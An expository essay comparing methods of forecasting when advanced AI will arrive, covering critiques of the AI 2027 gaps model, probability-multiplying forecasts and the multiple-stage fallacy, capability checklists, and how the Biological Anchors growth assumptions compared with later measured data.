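titotal thought the gaps method was worse in other ways. The S-shaped curve for RE-Bench reached 1.5 only because the forecasters had assumed a ceiling of 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve levelled off near the scores that AI had already reached. The simulation did not use the fitted curve anyway, but the date ranges that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. titotal also argued that the gaps are guesses about a technology that does not exist, which nobody can check against data. Extra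 parts then make the model more complicated without making it better supported. To show how little the data settle, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the time-horizon record. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, accepted some of this and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent a typical run of their model, and that it might be better to drop RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version they wrote before METR published its time-horizon data. They defended the ceiling, since reference solutions already score 1 and a curve that levels off at 0.5 makes no sense. They conceded that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary but maintained that some acceleration was plausible. For example, going from 100-year to 1,000-year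 tasks seemed easier to them than going from one-day to ten-day tasks.

The main disagreement was about what to do when data are missing. Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that a forecast should include every important factor, even if someone has to guess its size, and that theirs was the least bad model available. Their argument is a good reason to publish the model, since leaving out a gap amounts to guessing that it is zero, but it does not make the guesses more reliable. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

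The forecast also had less influence on the scenario than many readers assumed. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that the timelines forecast was mainly an account of the team's reasoning. They had started writing the scenario around Kokotajlo's median at the time, and moving its events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

titotal's most useful test was to run the model backwards. The formula for AI's effect on research implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The forecasters later disclosed a bug in this part of the code. Suppose AI currently makes algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast and a superhuman coder would make them improve 8.5 times as fast. The forecasters meant to interpolate between the gains over normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5. Halfway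 through the gaps, the factor should be

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.87

The code interpolated between the whole factors instead:

1.1 × √(8.5 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 3.06

It therefore greatly overstated AI's help in the middle of the period, which made the median date about nine months too early. That error is larger than Lifland's median for any gap except time horizon, and a reviewer who checked only the list of gaps would have missed it. The intended formula also removes the oddity that titotal found, because its factor cannot fall below 1 no matter how far back one runs it.

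### What has happened since

The first step of the method has been slower than its early dates suggested. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score on five of the seven RE-Bench tasks rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later. The median forecast in a survey of 421 people was 1.1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a score of 1.27 in February 2026. The two sources' scores are not fully comparable, since Google DeepMind gives 1.04 for the model that Epoch AI put at 1.13.

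No one appears to have published a score of 1.5. Companies have released much stronger models since February, so an AI may have passed that level without anyone reporting it. If no AI had passed it by November 2026, saturation came after Jurkovic's 80% interval ended, though still well within Lifland's.

Epoch AI also warns that a high RE-Bench score would not mean that AI can automate AI research, because the tasks are tidy and give quick feedback. Redwood Research's later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* provides evidence on how much feedback matters. It estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of 4. At three months per doubling, a factor of 4 corresponds to 6 months of progress and a factor of 20 to 13 months. Lifland's median for the feedback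 loops gap is also 6 months. This comparison does not exactly match the definition of the gap, but it suggests that the gap is larger than Lifland thought and closer to FutureSearch's 18.3 months.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the speed of actual progress with the speed in the scenario they co-wrote, where 100% means on schedule. Their February result was about 65%, averaged over categories such as revenue and computing power. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, and they did not want that subject to dominate. The mean over individual predictions was 75%.

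Some of the scores depend on what counts as the prediction. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that coding time horizons were moving at 66% of the pace on the graph that titotal had criticised, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does. AI's speed-up of software research scored only 17%. One of the scenario's authors explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the period.

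An outside count was also mixed. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* classified 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and 9 as not yet testable.

With later data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the grade to about 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and how one averages them. At that time Lifland was glad that in 2025 he had added a margin for unknown problems. His overall median of 2030 for the superhuman coder seemed to him more accurate than the model's December 2028.

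By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) thought that AI was speeding up research sooner than in the AI 2027 scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of AI 2027. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They did not grade the scenario's other predictions again.

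They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In the scenario, this milestone comes after the superhuman coder. So if they are right, the gaps method's original median of December 2028 for the coder was too late, even though a bug had moved it nine months earlier, and Lifland's extra margin made his forecast worse. It would still be hard to tell which gaps he had overestimated, because nobody has built the benchmarks that would show when an AI crosses each one.

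## Multiplying the probabilities of required advances

The AI 2027 forecasters gave each obstacle a size in months and added up the sizes. Other forecasters multiply the probabilities that the required advances arrive by a chosen year. They rely on the chain rule of probability. For three advances A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each probability assumes success on everything earlier in the list, and the list can be in any order.

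To find the milestone's median date, the forecaster repeats the calculation for other years until the product reaches 50%. With five independent and equally likely advances, this happens when each has an 87% chance of having arrived. The milestone's median therefore falls well after the median for any single advance.

### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

In 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest partly on how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the probability at 0.4%. Both worked on AI, Allyn-Feuer at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI, and both expected dramatic progress in the field over the next 20 years.

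The contest's milestone was AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI already at work throughout the economy, including in physical jobs, for under $25 an hour. An AI as intelligent as a person but too expensive to replace most workers would not count. They split the milestone into ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The last column shows the product of their estimates up to and including each row.

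| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
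| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The lowest estimate, 16%, combines two uncertain quantities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs, and gave an 80% chance that the true figure is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. They also estimated that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and will improve by at most about a hundredfold. Better software would have to make up the remaining shortfall of roughly a thousandfold.

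For the algorithms, they looked at how earlier predictions about AI had turned out. Of the 31 predictions they list for the arrival of self-driving cars, 27 had proved too early, and they could not yet grade the other four. They picked these examples to show how hard the problem is, so the list is not a fair sample of technology forecasts. They attributed the delays to the difficulty of collecting experience on real roads, which takes a car company years and billions of dollars, whereas a game-playing AI could practise on 44 million games in nine hours. Learning faster than humans would be difficult wherever feedback is this slow and expensive.

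Later events bear mostly on the first three conditions. Redwood Research estimated in March 2026 that public AI models could succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that take a person somewhere between a month and several years. The estimate assumes spending about as much on the AI as the person would cost. This is progress on both algorithms and cost, though only for one kind of work, and software engineers usually earn far more than $25 an hour. It also fits the argument about feedback, since AI has done best where results are easy to check. Success in software is weak evidence about robots or chip factories, and less than a fifth of the period in which a war or pandemic could intervene has passed.

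### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that forecasters should not multiply the probabilities of required stages at all. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

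Forecasters who multiply probabilities can fail to condition each one on the earlier successes. After winning the early contests, Trump would be a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. Silver knew that the chain rule requires this conditioning, but people who only imagine a surprising success tend to revise their views much less than people who see it happen.

The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose a milestone needs five advances and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. If they are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose that they share a cause. Perhaps one training method, itself 50% likely to work, would make each advance 90% likely, and without it each is only 10% likely. Each advance still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is

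0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster uses the right conditional probabilities, which are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%. The first success is strong evidence that the method works, so the second advance is then much more likely. A forecaster who recognizes this but raises the later probabilities only halfway from 50% to the correct figures gets 11% for all five advances.

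People prefer middling probabilities to high ones, and the resulting error compounds over a long list of conditions. If ten conditions are each 90% likely, the product is 35%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 80% gets 11%. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to this error, because 90% sounds rash to them. Yet the markets' 75% for Trump required probabilities of roughly 80% and 90% for the two remaining stages.

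Splitting a condition further can reveal the problem. If a forecaster gives "researchers invent the algorithms" a 60% probability, breaking it into three parts should not change that, so the parts should average about 84%. If the forecaster's estimates for the parts multiply to 30%, the length of the list is affecting the answer.

A forecast can err by treating optional routes as required. Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth. According to an earlier wording quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, this error did not seem to play a critical role in Silver's forecast, though it was common elsewhere.

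Two of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conditions are open to this objection. AI might transform the economy through office work and research before anyone builds good robots, although the contest's definition covers nearly all valuable tasks. Learning faster than humans is harder to defend as a requirement, because a company could let one AI learn a job at human speed and then copy it. But dropping both conditions raises the product only to 1.7%.

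Correlation between the conditions matters more. Suppose someone accepts the 60% for algorithms and all five derailment estimates, but thinks AI with the right algorithms would help solve the other technical problems, and so puts each of the four remaining technical conditions at 85%. The product is then 12%, about thirty times as high and just inside the judges' range. The dispute is mainly about how much success on one condition should raise the estimates for the others.

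### Replies to the objection

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these criticisms. They admit that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but deny that they ignored parallel routes or used unconditional probabilities. They say that they kept the steps general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and that their estimates for cheap chips and new factories would be substantially lower if they had not assumed success on the earlier steps. Conditioning lowered other estimates, because they expect that once AGI is in sight, governments will regulate more and rivals will be more likely to start wars.

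This fairly answers the objection that they multiplied the wrong kind of number, but it cannot show that they adjusted their probabilities enough. Their third and fifth conditions, for example, both depend on how much computation AGI needs. They estimate that making the chips would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. If running costs have already fallen below $25 an hour, the smaller wafer counts become more plausible. Whether that justifies a probability of 46% or 80% for chips and power is a matter of judgement.

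Yudkowsky's advice to give up the method goes too far. Silver's forecast is a single case, and it became famous because the unlikely outcome happened. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 2% should still happen about one time in fifty. Intuitive estimates of the whole can also be too high. Kahneman and Tversky's building planners were too confident of opening on time, and multiplying would have corrected them.

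*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that arguments from many alternative routes can also go wrong. Listing more routes makes an outcome look more likely, much as listing more requirements makes it look less likely. If any one of ten routes would lead to AGI by some year, and each has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If all ten depend on the same discovery, it could be as low as 10%.

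### Lists of missing abilities

In many AI forecasts of this type, someone lists what current AI cannot do and concludes, without any arithmetic, that AGI is far away. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It argues that the time to AGI is the time it takes to solve each one. But these may not be separate problems, because a way for AI to learn new tasks from a few examples would improve data efficiency and might well improve generalization and continual learning too.

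A more testable list of required advances appeared in 2023, in a comment on *AI Timelines*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40. Steve Newman, an engineer who had helped to build the program that became Google Docs, argued in the comment against the 4-year estimate. He said AI would have to complete software projects that take a skilled person a week, and he thought language models lacked two things that such projects require, long-term memory and the ability to explore (trying an idea, learning from the result and changing course). He doubted that anyone would solve these problems well enough for practical use by 2027, partly because there was little training data showing people working through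 a problem for days.

Newman's essay *I'm a Senior Software Engineer* (2023) compared a language model to an employee who is always on the first day of the job. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could take in about 25,000 words at once, which he generously counted as a day's reading. Besides memory, his list of needed abilities included solving puzzles, judgement and taste, clarity of thought, and understanding other people's minds. He did not think developers could achieve all of this by adding other systems, such as a database for memory, to a language model. He expected AI to need several advances as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models.

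Kokotajlo replied that the workarounds might be good enough after a few years of tinkering. He was right about software that is easy to check. Redwood Research's author wrote a program to organise the work of AI agents and gave it two projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour. With an hour or two of written guidance, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They could test their code and keep fixing it, so they could usually recover from a bad decision. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He attributed the change partly to the agents' greater coherence over long tasks.

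These agents seem to have managed without the human-like memory that Newman expected them to need. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* considers how far this could go, with manager AIs dividing up a project and keeping records good enough that no single agent has to understand the whole. Its author doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months, but thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

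Other items on Newman's list have held up better. Redwood Research found that AI still has poor taste and judgement in many areas, and that these are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to act as an agent. The two projects produced low-quality code. Newman had also suggested requiring AI to complete 80% of real engineering tasks of a given length, a stricter test than Redwood Research's 50% success rate. AI probably can't yet pass that test for week-long tasks.

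Some AI progress was faster than the participants in the dialogue had expected, and some was slower. In early 2025 Cotra wrote that AI had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected on programming tasks lasting a few hours. But she was still waiting for an assistant that could book her flights, which she had expected to come first. Erdil shortened his median from 40 years to 30.

### Scoring the list

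*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities from a widely used theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
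| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examined each gap in these scores and concluded that ordinary engineering would probably close all of them except long-term memory storage. They thought that gap needed a breakthrough, but perhaps only one as large as OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

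A straight line through the two totals gives a similar date. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and at that rate it would pass 95 around September 2028. But the score for long-term memory storage has stayed at zero, so it has no trend to extend, and the total cannot exceed 90 until it rises. Khoja's threshold therefore requires some progress on memory. This partly answers the objection in Reynolds's *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) that equal weights let a system with no lasting memory gain points elsewhere. The objection still applies to the claim that GPT-5 is about halfway to AGI, because the missing points may be much harder to gain than the earlier ones.

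Some of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacks may have a shared cause. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text, which suggests the models reason well but process images poorly. Better vision could therefore raise the scores for visual processing, reasoning and working memory together. These three account for 15 of the missing points, although some of the working-memory points depend on hearing.

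Nobody appears to have published scores for later models, so it is hard to say whether the forecast is on track. Khoja wrote in a later note on his article with Hiscott that the latest models had made him more confident in it. Even a score of 100 would not meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conditions, since it requires no robots, new chip factories or low running costs, so an 80% chance of one milestone by 2030 is compatible with a very small chance of the other by 2043. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

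### Why the errors tend to run in opposite directions

A software work breakdown tends to give a date that is too early, while a list of required advances tends to give one that is too late. There is less evidence for the second tendency, only a few cases and an arithmetic argument, but the two methods differ in ways that would produce this pattern.

Engineers who break down a project list steps they already know how to carry out. The steps they forget mostly add work, so the total comes out too low. A forecaster who lists missing advances is listing obstacles. The forecaster may forget some obstacles too, which would make the forecast too early, but will also miss undiscovered ways around the listed ones. In 2023 Newman could see that language models had no lasting memory, but it was much harder to see how far agents could get without it by testing their own code.

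Unnecessary items also distort a product more than a sum. If the lead engineer on the 30-week billing release adds an unnecessary two-week task, the estimate rises by 7%, whereas an unnecessary condition with a probability of 50% halves the forecast. Someone who doubts that AGI is near also has a reason to lengthen the list, while an engineer who wants to win a contract has a reason to keep it short.

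Ignoring correlation when adding up times makes the range too narrow but leaves the average total unchanged. When multiplying probabilities, the same mistake changes the forecast itself. For the five advances with a shared cause, it lowered the forecast from 30% to 3%.

A forecast about AI can still err in the same direction as a software plan. Khoja and Hiscott describe how developers could close each gap, mostly with methods they already have, so their list resembles a work breakdown more than a list of obstacles. Anything they have overlooked is more likely to be extra work than a shortcut.

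## Multiplying growth rates in the Biological Anchors forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs, as one of their ten steps. An earlier forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), relied on that comparison for most of its result. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated it as a draft report, and people usually call it Biological Anchors. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

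The forecast estimates how many years it will take to close the gap between the computation used to train the largest AI model of 2020 and the computation that would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020's algorithms. It divides this gap by the yearly growth of effective compute, which Cotra obtained by multiplying the growth rates of spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency.

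### Estimating the distance from the brain

Most of Cotra's estimates start from a neural network that does about as much computation as a human brain. The training cost is then

training operations = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the network performs per subjective second, which is the amount of thinking a person does in one second. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, then multiplied by ten because engineers' designs seemed less efficient than evolution's, which makes F about 10¹⁶.

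P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. Cotra estimated P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain, using the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. KP^α is the number of pieces of feedback that a network of this size needs to learn from. She took the constants K and α from experiments on smaller networks, and with these values KP^α is roughly 10¹³.

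H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience the network needs for each piece of feedback. If it gets useful feedback every 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10³ × 10¹³ = 10³² operations. If it gets feedback only once a year, training takes about 3 × 10³⁶. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

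She therefore used three ranges for H, added three other biological comparisons, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Assumption | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain performs in 32 years | 5% |
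| Genome | The network has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains performed during evolution | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are far too low | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from about 10²⁴ operations and the evolution anchor from about 10⁴¹. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude should not make anyone much more certain about the date. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, roughly twelve orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's distribution.

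### From a growth rate to a date

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025. After that, she expected spending to double every two years until it neared 1% of the largest economy's output. She also expected computation per dollar to double every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, an improvement of about 30% a year.

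The blog Astral Codex Ten later summarised these assumptions as growth in effective compute of about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years

That would put transformative AI in about 2042. Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth to slow. Once spending could rise only with the economy, at about 3% a year, effective compute would grow each year by a factor of 1.03 × 1.32 × 1.3, or about 1.8. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 account of the report, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

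In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model by making growth rates depend on how good AI had become, which Cotra's did not. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* summarises his version, in which investors spend more as AGI approaches and AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes seven years. The model reaches it sooner because the AI that can do 20% of the tasks helps to build its successors. According to Astral Codex Ten, the extension moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

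### How the growth rates turned out

Nobody can score the forecast date yet, but the assumed growth rates can be checked against data. In early 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* used this comparison in February 2026 to review both models. Effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, three times the assumed rate. At the observed rate, effective compute grows by twelve orders of magnitude in about 12 years instead of 22.

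Physical computation contributed a factor of 3.6 to the 10.7, and algorithms contributed a factor of 3.0, improving by 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%. The total growth Cotra and Davidson had assumed also happened to be 3.6. Dividing that by 1.3 for algorithms leaves about 2.8 for physical computation, so that assumption was also too low, but by much less. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecasts of spending and prices were close and that both models ignored the lengthening of training runs.

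The effect of correcting each factor is easy to calculate:

| Physical computation, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (assumed) | 1.3 (assumed) | 3.6 | 22 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 1.3 (assumed) | 4.7 | 18 |
| 2.8 (assumed) | 3.0 (measured) | 8.4 | 13 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 3.0 (measured) | 10.7 | 12 |

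Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten surplus years. Cotra had written of this factor, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and said she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of six image-recognition models. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a model from 2012, to reach the same accuracy. The computation needed therefore halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 68% a year. Cotra then lengthened the halving time. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but could not yet measure progress towards transformative AI, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

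This adjustment moved the starting figure in the wrong direction, but that explains less than half of the error. Even with the study's own 68%, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years. The larger problem was the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 image classifier was easy by 2019.

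The 200% is also less certain than the figures for physical computation, because Epoch AI's estimate combines different tests and cannot fully separate better algorithms from better training data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives the figure some support using a different method. It compared how AI's time horizon rises with training computation in two families of models and found about 3.5 times a year.

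### Multiplied factors in software cost models

Software estimators also multiply factors when they use a parametric model, a formula that calculates effort from a project's characteristics. The best known is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. For a project of middling difficulty, one version of it gives

person-months = 3.0 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.12 × the product of 15 multipliers

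The multipliers cover factors such as the required reliability, the complexity of the product and the ability of the staff. Each is 1 for an average project. A program of 50,000 lines with all ratings average takes about 240 person-months. If the estimator rates the analysts as very capable, their multiplier is 0.71 and the estimate falls to 170. If the analysts are actually very weak, the multiplier should have been 1.46 and the estimate 350. That one wrong rating makes the estimate about half what it should be, even if the size and the other fourteen ratings are right.

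As with lists of required advances, one wrong item distorts a product more than a sum, because doubling even a minor-looking factor doubles the result. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but Cotra's estimates for physical computation and algorithms were both too low.

Errors in a growth rate also compound. The actual yearly factor for algorithmic progress was 2.3 times the assumed one (3.0 ÷ 1.3), so after five years this error alone made the forecast of effective compute too low by a factor of about 65. The error in the date is far smaller because the date depends on the logarithm of the growth rate.

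Boehm fitted his multipliers to 63 finished projects, and a company can refit them to its own projects. Cotra had no finished transformative AI to calibrate against, and her data on algorithmic progress came from one study with six data points.

### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. The faster growth rates alone moved the date from 2040, Crox's figure for the original model, to late 2034. Astral Codex Ten writes that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, which wrongly suggests that faster growth explains the whole difference.

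The other change lowered the amount of computation assumed necessary for AGI. Davidson had assumed 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2022. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate of the gap between that level and full automation. That put the requirement at about 2 × 10³² operations, nearly four orders of magnitude lower. This change alone moved the date to 2032, a larger shift than the change in growth rates produced.

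Together, the two changes gave a forecast of late 2028. Crox's final figure of around 2030 also allows for more conservative assumptions about automation and for slower growth in computation, since training runs would otherwise soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A forecaster who accepts Epoch AI's data but keeps Davidson's threshold gets a date in the mid-2030s. The rest of the shift depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admitted is hard to ground in evidence.

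The threshold also matters more than the Astral Codex Ten retrospective suggests. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the threshold by about 30 million, or 7.5 orders of magnitude, which takes 13 years to cross at the assumed growth rate and 7 at the measured one. The retrospective treats the choice of horizon length as minor compared with the twelve orders of magnitude to cross.

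METR's time horizons also don't settle which value of H is right, although Astral Codex Ten argues that they rule out the shortest. The time horizons concern the tasks an AI can complete, whereas H concerns how it learns. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, which gives almost immediate feedback, yet models trained largely this way now complete tasks that take people hours.

### Why the sensitivity analysis missed the error

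A sensitivity analysis varies each input to see how much the result changes. Cotra published spreadsheets that let readers do this, along with aggressive and conservative versions of her own forecast. The most aggressive median she considered plausible was 2040, and the most conservative was 2080.

Varying algorithmic progress within Cotra's range would not have revealed the problem, because a halving time of two years gives 20 years for the twelve orders of magnitude and one of three and a half years gives 23. The factor looked unimportant because the range was narrow and its rates were too slow. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied only a fifth of the growth in effective compute at the assumed rates, but almost half at the measured rates.

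Other forecasters' inputs changed the answer a good deal. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, predicted several of the quantities in Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their predictions into the model and got a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra's own inputs had given a 50% chance by 2052. The results differed mainly because the superforecasters predicted slower growth in spending and slower falls in price, both of which Cotra turned out to have forecast fairly well.

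When the tournament asked superforecasters directly about transformative AI by 2070, their median was 3.75%, about a tenth of the probability their own inputs implied. This may be because they rejected Cotra's estimates of the computation needed, which the calculation left unchanged. Still, the gap shows how much a direct estimate and a decomposition can differ even when the same people contribute to both.

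### The objections and how they have fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the method was wrong from the start. He did not trust the biological comparisons, and he expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. He argued that if current methods would pay off only in the 2050s, someone would probably find a better one sooner. His conclusion that AI would come earlier than Cotra forecast looks right so far, but mostly because the existing approach improved faster than she assumed, rather than because researchers found a new one.

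His objection better fits a change that began around 2024, when companies started training models to spend more computation on reasoning before they answer, and time horizons started to grow faster. Cotra's product of growth rates had no factor for this change. According to Astral Codex Ten, it was too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind.

Yudkowsky also pointed to earlier failures of the same kind. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared computers with brains, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and by 1999 had moved the date to 2040. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that these precedents did little to undermine Cotra's report. Karnofsky had also argued, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*,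 that the method's value was in setting limits on the date. An upper limit in the 2050s may well be correct, but would be of little use to someone who has to prepare for AI in the 2030s.

The blogger nostalgebraist called the model an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips, would continue. That objection has mattered little, because AI has advanced quickly enough that the trend may not need to last for decades. But nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on one paper about image classifiers. The broader complaint was correct that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly supported numbers.

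Defenders can reply that the structure of the model made this error easy to find. Effective compute has remained a useful measure of progress, and once better data arrived, anyone could replace the 30% and recalculate. If Cotra had only announced "2052", critics would have had no inputs to correct. Some readers doubt that a single factor caused the error, and suspect that she would have adjusted other inputs if the model had given a date that in 2020 seemed absurdly early. There is no direct evidence of this, but when Cotra moved her median up to 2040 in 2022, she did it mainly by changing other parts of the model, so it could produce different dates without a change to its estimate of algorithmic progress.

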